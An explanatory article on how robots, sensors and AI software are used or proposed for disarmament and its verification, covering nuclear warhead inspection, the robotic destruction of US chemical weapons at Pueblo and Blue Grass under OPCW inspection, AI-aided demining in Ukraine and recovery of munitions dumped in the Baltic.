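# Using autonomous machines to carry out and verify disarmament

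## What would it mean for machines to carry out disarmament?

Disarmament is the removal and destruction of weapons. Arms control is broader and covers any agreed limit on weapons, including limits that do not require destroying any. Both depend on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state has done what it agreed to do. So far, people have done nearly all of this work. Technicians take the weapons apart, and inspectors from a rival state or an international body check the result.

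The idea of using machines for some disarmament work is older than present-day AI. In 1982 Frank Dean of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, described ROBIN, a way to collect data inside nuclear plants while giving inspectors minimal access. *Robotic and Remote Inspections for Nuclear Safeguards, Verification, and Beyond* (2024), from Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, cites his paper in its account of robotic inspection. In the most ambitious version, autonomous machines would collect weapons, take them apart and destroy the nuclear or biological material in them, while software would decide whether each state had complied. No state or international body has adopted such a scheme, though a few parts of it have long been in use and others have been proposed but not built.

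The nuclear proposals have two practical motives. Plutonium exposes the people who work near it to radiation, and a human inspector who gets close to a warhead may learn things its owner wants to hide.

### One weapon, from declaration to disposal

Suppose the owner of a nuclear warhead mounted on a missile has agreed to give up the warhead. The owner is called the host, and whoever comes to check is called the inspector.

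The process begins with a declaration, in which the host states what it has and where. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US-Russian treaties START I and New START both relied on regular exchanges of declarations covering the type, location and number of the limited items. Even if every warhead on the list exists, the host may keep others in a bunker that the list leaves out. Specialists call this the problem of completeness.

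The finding stage involves locating declared warheads and searching for undeclared ones, which is much harder. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme even though international inspectors were visiting its declared nuclear sites. South Africa, by contrast, gave up its weapons voluntarily and let inspectors go "any time, anywhere" to reconstruct what it had made. Some analysts hope that AI searches of satellite images will help with this stage.

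In the next stage, collection, a crew takes the warhead off its missile, stores it at the base, moves it to a long-term store and later drives it to a dismantlement plant. These moves make up the first five of the 14 steps in the *Phase I Summary Report* (2017) of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, set up the partnership in 2014, and more than 25 states joined. Throughout the journey, the inspector relies on seals, tags and cameras to maintain a chain of custody, a record showing that the item destroyed is the item that was checked. The record must be unbroken because a gap of an hour might be enough time to swap the warhead.

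The inspector also needs confirmation that the object is a real warhead. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) defines the task as accepting objects that are nuclear weapons and rejecting objects that are not, without revealing sensitive facts to inspectors, such as the amount or isotopic make-up of the material. The paper calls this "authentication", but inspectors also use that word for checking their own equipment, so "confirmation" is a clearer term for checking the warhead.

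A quick disabling step could then make the warhead unusable before anyone takes it apart. IPNDV's model has no separate step for this and leaves the weapon intact until dismantlement.

Dismantlement means separating the warhead into its components, most importantly the high explosive and the pit, which is the fissile core of the weapon's first stage. Fissile material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. In IPNDV's scenario, the warhead enters the restricted area in a sealed container and the inspectors stay outside. They can measure what goes in and comes out, and guard the boundary, but they don't see the dismantlement itself.

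The pit still exists after dismantlement, and a state could build it into another weapon. Disposition turns the material into a form that is hard to use in weapons again. Under the Megatons to Megawatts programme, Russia diluted weapons-grade uranium and American power reactors burned it as fuel. Inspectors would then keep monitoring the material and the factories, because no disarmament step is wholly irreversible. Mayhew and colleagues point out that a state with the political will can always make new material and new weapons, so a treaty can only increase the time and money needed.

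Their report also explains why verification has to get stricter as arsenals shrink. If a state with a limit of 4,000 warheads hides a tenth of that number, the military balance changes much less than if a state does the same under a limit of 100. Once every other weapon is gone, one or two hidden warheads could have strategic consequences.

Real programmes will differ from this outline. *Concepts for multilateral verification of reductions in nuclear weapons*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), cautions that the 14 steps are a model and that each country's dismantlement would reflect its own weapons programme. A robot built for one state's plant may therefore be little use in another's. The outline fits biological weapons even less well, because a laboratory can regrow a living agent from a small sample, so counting items proves little.

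### Four jobs for a machine

A machine could do any of four jobs along this path. A handler moves, dismantles or destroys weapons. An inspector measures them. A judge decides from the evidence whether the state has complied, and an enforcer acts against a state that has not.

People can also keep more or less control over the machine. Sandia National Laboratories' *Robotics Research and Development at Sandia* distinguishes between robots that run a program, use sensors to guide their work, or follow a human operator at a distance. Under remote control, a person directs each movement. A fixed program repeats steps that engineers set in advance, and it copes badly with a corroded bolt or a barrel in the wrong place. An autonomous machine chooses its next step based on what its sensors detect, within the limits its designers set.

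Machines that handle warhead parts have the longest record. After the Cold War, thousands of retired US warheads went back to the Pantex plant near Amarillo, Texas. Sandia National Laboratories' *Never-Tiring Robots Help Dismantle Nuclear Weapons Faster, More Safely* describes robotic work cells for handling pits, gas generators and other parts. Ben Ames, a trade journalist, reported that a robot at Pantex had handled pits since 2001 to spare the staff radiation. In both projects, the United States used robots inside its own weapons plant for its own purposes. The projects show that machines can handle warhead parts, but not whether a foreign inspector would believe the result.

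Measuring machines with little or no autonomy are also routine. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a worldwide network of some 300 stations whose sensors detect acoustic waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests, and human analysts then work out the source. Mobile robot inspectors are newer. *Assessing the applicability of modern robotics to nuclear arms control verification*, a project of the London research group VERTIC, examined whether a semi-autonomous robot could replace the person at a dismantlement site. *Toward Autonomous Robotic Inspections Of Nuclear Facilities Using Directionally-sensitive Neutron Detectors* presents an "inspector bot" from Princeton that carries neutron detectors on a wheeled base.

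Today, governments judge whether a state has broken a treaty. The US-Russian treaties set up joint commissions where the two sides argued over suspected violations, which took as much diplomacy as fact-finding. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating and its commission failed to settle the dispute. Software might give such a commission better evidence. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report on a meeting of 20 specialists, lists areas where AI could help, including analyzing satellite imagery, detecting possible nuclear tests and combining several sources, but it also warns that better tools cannot resolve a dispute when a state is unwilling to cooperate. AI enforcement is still only an idea, and a contested one, though President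 Trump went further than the workshop report in September 2025 when he proposed an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons.

| Job | System or proposal | Degree of delegation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | Robots for warhead parts at Pantex (Sandia National Laboratories) | Low: the plant's staff decide what to dismantle | Used |
| Inspector | Robot in place of a person at a dismantlement site (VERTIC) | Partial: semi-autonomous measurement | Studied 2012–14 |
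| Inspector | Princeton's neutron-detecting "inspector bot" | Partial: autonomous search | Prototype built |
| Judge | AI that helps analysts combine evidence (Pugwash) | Low, if people can really reject its output | Suggested |
| Judge | US proposal for AI verification of the biological weapons ban | Not specified | Announced 2025 |
| Enforcer | AI with authority to act against a violator | Full | Suggested |

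In the table, delegation means leaving a decision to a machine so that it takes effect without a person approving it. This is different from autonomy, though the two are easily confused. People delegate almost nothing to a robot that steers itself around a warhead store if an inspector later decides what its measurements mean, but they delegate a great deal to a crude program with a single threshold if a "fail" automatically triggers sanctions.

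An official who approves a system's output has only nominal control if the system selects which information the official sees, frames the options or leaves too little time to think. The Pugwash participants worried about such systems. *The use of robots for arms control treaty verification*, an early exploratory report by a specialist in robots for severely disabled people, expresses particular interest in designs that include a human operator in the control scheme.

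### Why neither side trusts the other's machine

The inspector wants proof that the container holds a warhead and not some other radioactive object made to look like one, while the host wants to reveal nothing beyond that. These aims conflict because the radiation that identifies a warhead can also reveal its design. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit neutrons and gamma rays that identify them, but the surrounding parts of the warhead absorb and distort those emissions. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the distortion can reveal the weapon's internal structure to an inspector and can also help a cheat pass off a fake.

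The host has a legal reason for secrecy as well as a military one. VERTIC warns in its project description that leaking design data, even unintentionally, could violate the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop their spread. Secrecy applies even inside the host's own laboratories. According to Ames, the Sandia engineers who built the pit-handling robot for Pantex designed it around a bowling ball because the exact dimensions of the pits were classified.

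VERTIC set out to study whether a robot could enter the room, take the measurement and keep every classified number inside the building. But each side would have reason to distrust a robot built by the other. The inspector would worry that the host's robot had a hidden switch that made it pass anything the host put in front of it, and the host would worry that the inspector's robot concealed a memory chip or transmitter.

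Each side therefore needs its own check on the equipment. Authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment gives true readings, and certification is the host's check that it is safe and reveals no secrets. These checks conflict, because the more freely an inspector can open and probe a device that has just measured a warhead, the more the inspector might learn about the warhead.

The usual solution is an information barrier, which is equipment that measures the secret object and shows only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed one for plutonium under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The effort lost political momentum while questions remained about how to authenticate the equipment and what would count as irreversible. Mayhew and colleagues call some later systems for identifying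 warheads "somewhat mature", but say no treaty has yet used one.

### Treaties and agencies in December 2026

Two international agencies already inspect on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. It counts and measures material at declared sites, and since 1997 states have been able to use a model agreement to grant it wider access to look for undeclared sites. The IAEA has no standing mandate to watch a nuclear-armed state dismantle its warheads. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declare their stocks, destroy them under inspection and accept visits to related facilities.

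The Biological Weapons Convention bans a third class of weapon but has no comparable inspectorate, because its members never agreed on a verification protocol. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. START I scored 58.69 and New START 56.84, compared with 18.82 for the Biological Weapons Convention. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the scores are less precise than the decimals suggest, but the gap is wide. They attribute it more to politics than to the danger of the weapons, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks of each other.

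Even those strict checks mostly did not extend to warheads. The US-Russian treaties counted launchers, missiles, submarines and bombers, verified the destruction of surplus ones, and dealt with warheads mainly through counting rules. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) attributes this to the lack of a reliable method for verifying that a warhead had been dismantled. Mayhew and colleagues, who include Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator on several of these treaties, give a strategic reason, which is that the treaties aimed to prevent a surprise attack and a warhead in storage could not take part in one. Both reasons can be true, but if the strategic one is, better measuring machines would remove only part of the obstacle. Governments would also have to decide that stored warheads matter.

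Mayhew and colleagues expect negotiations to turn to warheads next. Warheads are hard to see by satellite because they are small, so inspections would have to be more intrusive. They suggest that new technical tools could partly replace people on site.

For now, there are no negotiations in which such tools could be used. New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty, which was the last binding limit on the two largest arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year, but President Trump did not take up the offer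 and wanted a new agreement that included China, which refused. The NPT still binds its members, as does the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms* therefore goes too far when it opens by stating that no nuclear arms control agreement is now in force anywhere.

Talks about nuclear arms have continued but have not become negotiations. American and Russian officials discussed a possible multilateral treaty in Geneva on 23 February, according to *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (Fakti.bg, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to hold dialogue on nuclear risks* lists other points from their declaration, which concern the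 United Nations, energy supplies and international courts. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the nuclear pledge useful but "woefully insufficient" and noted that the five established nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

AI came up before the summit, but for a different purpose. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The next scheduled step on verification is a United Nations group of scientific experts on nuclear disarmament verification, which Mayhew and colleagues expect to begin work in 2027.

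## Have machines already destroyed weapons under international inspection?

Machines have already destroyed chemical weapons on a large scale under international inspection. In the summer of 2023, the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons at two plants, Pueblo in Colorado and the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky. Robots did much of the dismantling while OPCW inspectors followed the work. Pueblo destroyed 780,078 shells and mortar rounds filled with mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, and finished on 22 June. Blue Grass destroyed 101,764 rockets and shells, most of them filled with the nerve agents sarin or VX, and finished on 7 July. These counts come from PEO ACWA's *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Overview* (2026), a summary by the US military office that ran both plants. The two sites held only the last tenth of the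 American stockpile.

### From the bunker to the scrap heap

The rocket line at Blue Grass is the easiest to follow, because the programme released video of it, with each step captioned on DVIDS, the US military's media service. The rockets arrived from the depot's bunkers on pallets, inside sealed transport containers. Workers tested the air in each container for traces of nerve agent before opening it. They unpacked the rockets by hand, loaded them onto a cart and checked each one for leaks with a machine that produced an image much like an X-ray. Then they placed the rockets on a feeder, which passed them one at a time to a conveyor.

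The Salt Lake Tribune's *U.S. is destroying the last of its once-vast chemical weapons arsenal* (2023), an eyewitness account first published in the New York Times, describes the point at which robots took over as "the last time humans would ever handle the weapons", which is nearly right. In a chamber built to contain an explosion, a robot placed the rocket in a cutting machine, which sliced through the shipping tube and then cut the warhead from the motor. A second robot moved the warhead to another room, where automated equipment punched holes in it and drained the agent. More robots sealed the empty warhead in a container, labelled it and carried it to a skid.

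People rejoined the process at this point, loading the skids onto a truck that took the drained but still contaminated warheads back to a bunker. The plant destroyed the warheads in a static detonation chamber, a heated vessel that sets off any explosive and breaks down the remaining agent. It destroyed the last one on 11 September 2025, more than two years after the United States declared its last weapon destroyed. The warheads did not delay that declaration because PEO ACWA classes them, once drained, as contaminated waste.

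The plant mixed the drained nerve agent with water and caustic soda, then heated and stirred the mixture. Tankers took the product, called hydrolysate, to a site outside Port Arthur, Texas, to be burned.

Pueblo's line for artillery shells worked similarly. A delegation from the OPCW's governing council toured the plant in April 2019, and OPCW's *Visit by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2019) records what it learned. Robots removed the explosives in one building, and machines in a second building removed the mustard. Each shell had a tube down its middle, the burster well, which held the charge meant to burst it open. U.S. Army's *Colorado plant uses present-day technologies to clean up past* (2016) explains that the draining machine collapsed this tube to reach the mustard. The plant washed the empty shell and heated it to 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit (about 540 Celsius) for 15 minutes,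 after which the steel could be scrapped. Hot water and caustic solution neutralised the mustard. After a laboratory test confirmed this, bacteria in tanks broke the liquid down to brine. The leftover salt contained heavy metals, so it still counted as hazardous waste.

### What people still decided

The Army delegated very little to the robots, which repeated a set sequence for each type of weapon. When the type changed, engineers refitted the line and reprogrammed the robots. People decided which weapons were fit for the line, tested the neutralised liquid before it moved on, and chose the order of work. At Blue Grass, they started the main plant on nerve-agent shells because the rockets were more complicated. At Pueblo, more than 1,600 people worked at the plant at its peak, according to PEO ACWA's *Pueblo Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026).

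A fixed sequence works badly when the munitions are no longer alike, and decades in storage had changed these. Some shells had leaked, and in others the mustard had solidified or the pressure had risen. A 2011 X-ray survey at Blue Grass found solidified mustard in many shells. The automated line could not have drained those, so all 15,492 mustard shells there went to a detonation chamber instead. At Pueblo, a small unit called the Explosive Destruction System handled 925 problem items, including a few sample bottles. It cut them open with explosive charges inside a sealed vessel, then pumped in chemicals to neutralise the contents.

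Pueblo's 97,106 mortar rounds caused the most trouble. Each had a metal baffle welded inside, often caked with mustard, and the only opening was three quarters of an inch wide. DeSmet (2024), in *Automated Disassembly of Deadly Weapons*, describes the machine his company built for them. It pulled out the burster well, sucked up the liquid through a tube and pushed in a wand with ten nozzles, which sprayed the inside for 80 seconds while the machine turned the round back and forth. Five weeks before the end, the sensors began to corrode. Workers in protective suits and five layers of gloves had to go in and rebuild the machines, for at most 90 minutes at a time. The designers had planned for such repairs and avoided small screws, and a repair that might have needed eight entries into the toxic area took one.

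### What the inspectors checked

Verification began in the storage areas, well before robots handled any shells. The United States declared all 102 bunkers in Pueblo's chemical storage area, and the OPCW inspected the site 24 times between 1997 and September 2018. Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success* reports that during the 25th such inspection at Blue Grass, inspectors accounted for every weapon in storage and reviewed the paperwork for everything shipped to the plant since the previous visit. Inspectors can check the storage count against the shipping records, since a shell that has left storage should arrive at the plant.

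The OPCW kept a permanent presence at Pueblo, escorted by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The OPCW's public *Modifications to the Facility Agreement* (2018) gives the detailed rules for one part of the site, the Explosive Destruction System. That system needed only two or three inspectors, so its figures don't apply to the main plant. The main plant probably followed the same approach, because the OPCW has a model agreement for all plants that destroy chemical weapons continuously.

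Under the Pueblo agreement, the Americans gave at least four hours' notice before a shipment left the store and stated how many weapons of which type it contained. Inspectors could count the weapons on arrival and have the holding area sealed overnight. They watched on camera as workers unpacked each weapon and loaded it into the vessel. Five cameras were reserved for the inspectors, who could have the recorder sealed. It could hold about a week of footage. Inspectors could also ask to search any vehicle leaving the plant, which matters because the simplest way to cheat would be to drive a weapon out.

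Plant staff then took samples of the liquid waste while inspectors watched. The inspectors could have a sample split three ways, with one part for analysis on site, one for themselves and one for the host. The agent counted as destroyed once mustard made up less than 0.1 percent of the waste by weight. Nobody could sample the agent in a weapon before the detonation, so inspectors had to identify it afterwards from two breakdown products, 1,4-thioxane and 1,4-dithiane, which indicated mustard.

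The last check came on 9 August 2023, a month after the final rocket was destroyed, when inspectors verified that no chemical munitions remained in storage at Blue Grass, Garrard Central Record reported. By then, OPCW (2023) had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles worldwide, 72,304 tonnes since 1997. It also planned to keep monitoring the two plants while they closed and disposed of their waste.

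Despite this access, much of the equipment belonged to the host. The United States installed the cameras, including the five reserved for inspectors, and plant staff steered the others. American personnel attached the tags, collected most of the samples and kept the memory cards from the inspectors' digital cameras. The agreement's list of the OPCW's own installed monitoring instruments is blank. An inspector who distrusted the host might object to all of these arrangements.

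They were tolerable because the inspectors did not depend on any single device. A faked video would have had to match the count in the bunkers, the chemicals in the waste and the torn metal that came out of the vessel. The United States also had little to gain by cheating, because the weapons were obsolete and it had spent decades trying to get rid of them, so a state that wanted to keep its weapons would be a harder test.

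### Thirty times the first estimate

Defense officials once expected to destroy the whole stockpile in a few years for about $1.4 billion. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, it took decades longer and cost close to $42 billion. Totals depend on what they include. The estimate of about $36 billion that American officials gave the OPCW delegation in 2019 left out storage and emergency planning for the surrounding towns. The United States had already spent $24 billion of that at the seven sites that finished before Pueblo and Blue Grass.

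The schedule slipped just as badly. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States to finish destroying its chemical weapons by April 2007. Extensions moved the deadline to 30 September 2023, and the two plants finished more than two months before then (Rozei 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*).

Destroying these weapons took so long partly because nobody designed them to be taken apart, so explosive and poison sit side by side in a casing that may have leaked. But much of the delay came from a long argument over how to destroy them. The public learned how large the stockpile was only after 5,600 sheep died next to an Army test site in Utah in 1968. The Army first proposed loading old munitions onto ships and sinking them, which caused an outcry, and then proposed burning the stockpile in incinerators. Craig Williams, a cabinetmaker who lived five miles from the Blue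 Grass depot, began organising against the incinerator there in 1984. Incinerators destroyed a large part of the stockpile elsewhere, but campaigners blocked them in four states.

In 1996 Congress set up a programme to find alternatives to incineration, and the Pentagon chose neutralisation for Pueblo in 2002 and for Blue Grass in 2003. As late as 2019 Blue Grass still planned to treat its hydrolysate, the liquid waste from neutralisation, on site with very hot water under high pressure. It eventually sent the liquid to Texas to be incinerated.

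The dates at Pueblo give a rough idea of how much time better robots could have saved. Builders broke ground in 2004 and finished construction in 2012, and the main plant started work in 2016. The main plant destroyed its first shell twenty years after the act of Congress and needed only about seven more years to reach the last one. Better machines might have shortened the testing before 2016, but they could not have settled a dispute about what people would accept in their air.

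The machines mattered a good deal during those seven years. The main plant at first processed about 125 shells a day. It had destroyed 107,530 by March 2019, and at the initial rate the rest would have taken almost 15 more years. But by then the plant had reached about 300 a day, mostly by catching faults before they stopped the line. An early review of Pueblo's design by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had warned that safety rules might require all three disassembly machines to stop whenever someone repaired one. For a plant like this, a robot that rarely breaks and is easy to fix may be more useful than a more advanced one.

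The mortar machine is harder to judge. Pueblo's manager, Kim Jackson, believed that without it the plant would have finished several months after the deadline. Her estimate appears in an article by the president of the company that sold the machine, so it deserves somewhat less weight. Arms Control Association's *Colorado Chemical Weapon Stockpile Site on Target to Meet Destruction Deadline* calculated in mid-2022 that three detonation chambers could destroy the remaining mortar rounds in eight or nine months, well before the deadline. But this assumed 360 rounds a day with no stoppages, and the chambers were then destroying about 100. The new machine seems to have been a sensible precaution against missing the deadline, and may have been necessary to meet it.

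A plant cost about $1 million a day to run, so finishing one a year earlier would have saved roughly $365 million, less than 1 percent of the $42 billion. Safety is a better argument for the robots than cost. As late as 2014, workers at Blue Grass were separating warheads from rocket motors by hand to prepare for tests, according to staff quoted in Assembly Magazine.

### Where the precedent stops

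At both plants, the owner of the weapons also owned and ran the machines. The Pueblo agreement barred inspectors from operating the facility, so they had to ask an American to do anything they wanted done. Pueblo and Blue Grass are good evidence that robots can do the work and that outsiders can check it, but neither plant used a machine that two rivals shared or that the inspector owned.

The weapons also had few secrets left. Chemical munitions share a basic design, a thin shell filled with liquid and a small charge to burst it, and the Army published film of robots cutting them open. Knowing exactly what was in the waste would not help an inspector build a better weapon. In a nuclear plant, the same kind of film and samples would reveal the warhead's design. The OPCW could also confirm that the chemical agent had been destroyed, because a laboratory can show that neutralised mustard is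 no longer mustard. Dismantling a nuclear warhead leaves its pit intact.

The third limit is that this record covers only declared weapons. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the convention, so they owe the OPCW no declaration. Russia joined, declared about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in 2017. In 2023, however, Pentagon officials said that Russia appeared to have kept undeclared stocks, and Rozei reports similar accusations from the OPCW and many governments. She also notes that Russia has used chemical weapons in assassinations.

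Syria is the clearer case because OPCW teams found that it used chemical weapons several times between 2013 and 2018, even though it joined the convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile with American help. In September 2023 it was still accused of holding secret stocks. Bashar al-Assad, whose forces carried out the attacks, fell from power in December 2024, so a different government now has to account for anything he left behind. Better cameras at a destruction plant would not have exposed a hidden stock in either country, because a plant receives only the weapons that a country hands over.

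## Can autonomous machines find and collect weapons?

The robots at Pueblo and Blue Grass worked on shells that the Army had already counted and stored in bunkers. Elsewhere, someone has to find and collect the weapons before a plant can destroy them. Machines now help with this in two fields, clearing landmines and recovering munitions dumped at sea. They do much of the searching, but people still steer most of the machines that touch the weapons. In both fields, the weapons usually have no owner nearby who is trying to keep them.

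### Mine clearance in Ukraine

Mines and other explosives contaminate more than 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, about the area of Greece, and clearance teams have made nearly 42,000 square kilometres safe. These figures are from the state-run body Demine Ukraine, cited in *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The search for mines now often starts from the air. The HALO Trust, a demining charity with 1,350 Ukrainian staff, photographs fields from drones and trains software to pick out mines in the pictures. HALO puts the software's accuracy at around 70 percent. SpotlightAI, a rival product from the company Safe Pro, maps what it finds for the teams on the ground. According to a study described in Euromaidan Press' *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025), teams using SpotlightAI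 found 550 percent more suspicious items per hectare than traditional surveys and worked 300 percent faster. These figures don't show what share of the mines the teams detected, because a suspicious item may turn out to be a tin can, and a team can find many more items than before and still miss some.

Cameras miss what lies underground, so other drones carry magnetometers, which detect buried metal by how it disturbs the magnetic field. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has trained its specialists to use them before anyone walks into a field, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine trains demining specialists to use unique drone-mounted magnetometers*. In June 2025, after a joint pilot, the United Nations' development agency gave the State Emergency Service a Ukrainian-made aerial detection system called Mines Eye (UNDP, 2025). But the service still cannot analyse its drone images with AI, according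 to Adevărul's *Cum folosește Ucraina inteligența artificială pentru a curăța terenurile minate. Rezultate spectaculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report.

Machines on the ground are much less independent. North of Kyiv, Oleksandr Liatsevych uses a joystick and virtual-reality glasses to steer a converted digger from a steel cage a few metres away. The digger scoops up contaminated earth and feeds it through a grinder. A person also drives the DMR-7 by remote control. This machine blows soil away from a suspicious object with compressed air, and could cut a job that takes up to 45 minutes with a shovel to about five. Some safety rules require remote driving, although operators told the Guardian that it can be slower than driving from the cab. In the woods near Liatsevych's digger, a deminer was searching for a mine by hand.

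A demonstration at a demining technology event in Ukraine in 2026 came closest to a complete robotic clearance. A drone inspected a ruined building, used AI to build a three-dimensional model and marked the explosives on it. A ground robot with an arm then cleared its own path and removed them. Odessa Journal described this as the first live demonstration of the whole sequence using only unmanned systems. An operator may still have controlled every movement of the arm, since "unmanned" means only that nobody was aboard the machines. At the same event, a Ukrainian colonel quoted by UNDP said that a good drone is not enough, because its data must also reach the deminers quickly.

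Ground robots can drive themselves in some conditions. UA.NEWS's *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reported that a Ukrainian National Guard regiment sent one nearly 20 kilometres without an operator intervening. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a model for the robot, and operators kept watching for mines and enemy drones. Nobody can scan a minefield from the ground in advance, so a clearance robot would have a harder job.

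It is hard to tell how much any of this has sped up the work. Mine Action Review's *Clearing CMR 2026 Ukraine* (2026) found that the area cleared of cluster munitions had grown almost fourfold compared with 2024, but it attributes the rise to extra staff, heavy machines, drones and sensors together. More people with metal detectors would have cleared more land even without AI.

### Why a 95 percent detector is not good enough

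When a clearance team hands land back, the people who will plough it and let their children play on it need to know how many mines are left. They can infer little about that from the number removed.

Suppose a field contains 1,000 mines and a detector finds 95 percent of them, leaving 50. If a second search has the same 95 percent chance of finding each remaining mine, it will leave about two or three. This assumes that the second search's misses are independent of the first's. But if 40 of the 50 are plastic mines with too little metal for the sensor to register, every further search with that sensor will miss those 40.

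In real fields, repeated searches often miss mines for the same reason. Army Recognition's *British Army tests AI drone for landmine detection* reports that wet soil changes how radar behaves and that plants hide the signs of a mine. A second flight over the same wet field would repeat most of the first flight's mistakes. A second search helps more if it uses a different kind of sensor, so demining groups in Ukraine are also trying ground-penetrating radar and devices that detect explosives instead of metal.

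Software is another shared cause of error, because an image detector learns from pictures of particular mines on particular ground and may do worse when the season, soil or camera changes. This problem is called domain shift, and *SULAND v2* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting surface mines from drones and ground robots under such changes. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (2026) compares ways of finding one small scatterable mine in hyperspectral images, which record light in many narrow bands and can distinguish materials that look alike to an ordinary camera.

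HALO's 70 percent looks poor by this standard. If it is the share of mines found, one pass would leave 300 of the 1,000, and five fully independent passes would be needed to leave only two or three. It might instead be the share of alarms that turn out to be real, which would not measure how many mines were missed. Either way, such software can still help decide where to send deminers first, but it cannot establish that a field is safe.

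Proving that a detector is good enough is also hard, because nobody knows how many mines a real minefield contained. Testers therefore plant their own. In one trial designed to resemble Ukrainian conditions, they laid 27 mines and other explosives in 1.44 hectares of mixed ground. They laid only six in a second area of 5.75 hectares, partly to measure false alarms. UNDP's *Humanitarian mine action trials show promise of innovation in Ukraine* concluded that the systems in this round of testing were good at finding metal objects but needed further tests for Ukraine's more complicated contamination.

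Even a perfect score on 27 items would be weak evidence of reliability, because a detector that misses one mine in ten would still find all 27 about 6 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that it finds at least 95 percent of mines, a detector would have to find 59 in a row, and to show with the same confidence that it finds at least 99 percent, about 300. These figures assume that the planted mines resemble real ones, an assumption that domain shift undermines.

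False alarms use up time. A more sensitive detector misses fewer weapons but reacts to more scrap metal, and someone has to dig up each piece. Digging up 1,000 false alarms would take 750 hours at 45 minutes each, but only about 83 hours at five minutes each. A faster digging machine could therefore make a field safer, because the team would have time to make its detectors more sensitive and check the extra alarms.

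### Munitions on the seabed

About 1.6 million tonnes of old munitions lie in German waters. The Allies sank most of them after 1945 as part of disarming Germany, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Unexploded munitions in the sea*. The Allies managed to collect these munitions, but eighty years later the casings are rusting through and releasing toxic explosives, and Germany is collecting the weapons again.

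Germany ran a pilot recovery in the western Baltic from summer 2024 to autumn 2025 as part of a €100 million programme. Survey ships and underwater vehicles mapped the dumps, and crews then identified, lifted and sorted the munitions. The ministry calls the detection and retrieval "partially automated", which can still leave a person steering the machine. Smithsonian magazine's *Massive Effort Is Underway to Rid the Baltic Sea of Sunken Bombs* describes a seabed crawler that an engineer controlled with a joystick from a ship 40 feet above.

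The trials involved small amounts of ordnance. One, off Boltenhagen, aimed to remove 15 tonnes, according to The Maritime Executive's *German Divers Begin Testing Retrieval System for Seabed Ordnance*. The German part of the Baltic alone holds around 300,000 tonnes.

The machines worked, with some difficulty. *Government pledges millions for munitions recovery* (Steiner and v. Lamezan, 2024, updated July 2026) reports that they needed more sensitive grippers and better lighting. Corrosion had cemented some munitions to the seabed, and others had sunk metres into the mud. In one area the magnetic survey found so many anomalies that crews struggled to find places free of munitions for the legs of their work platforms. Explosives also become more sensitive to knocks as they age, so rough handling by a gripper could set one off.

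Crews had more success with record-keeping. They tested a data system designed to record each item's path from the seabed to its destruction, much like the chain of custody an arms inspector needs.

The worst hold-up was on land and, as at Pueblo, better robots would not have removed it. GEOMAR's *Roadmap for Munition Recovery* (2026), from the ocean research centre in Kiel that helped map the dumps, reports that crews had to stop for a time and could not bring the munitions ashore as planned. They put many of them back on the seabed in lockable steel containers, to be kept there until a disposal platform is available. The platform's legal basis was still unsettled in April 2026. GEOMAR calls for better cooperation between companies and authorities.

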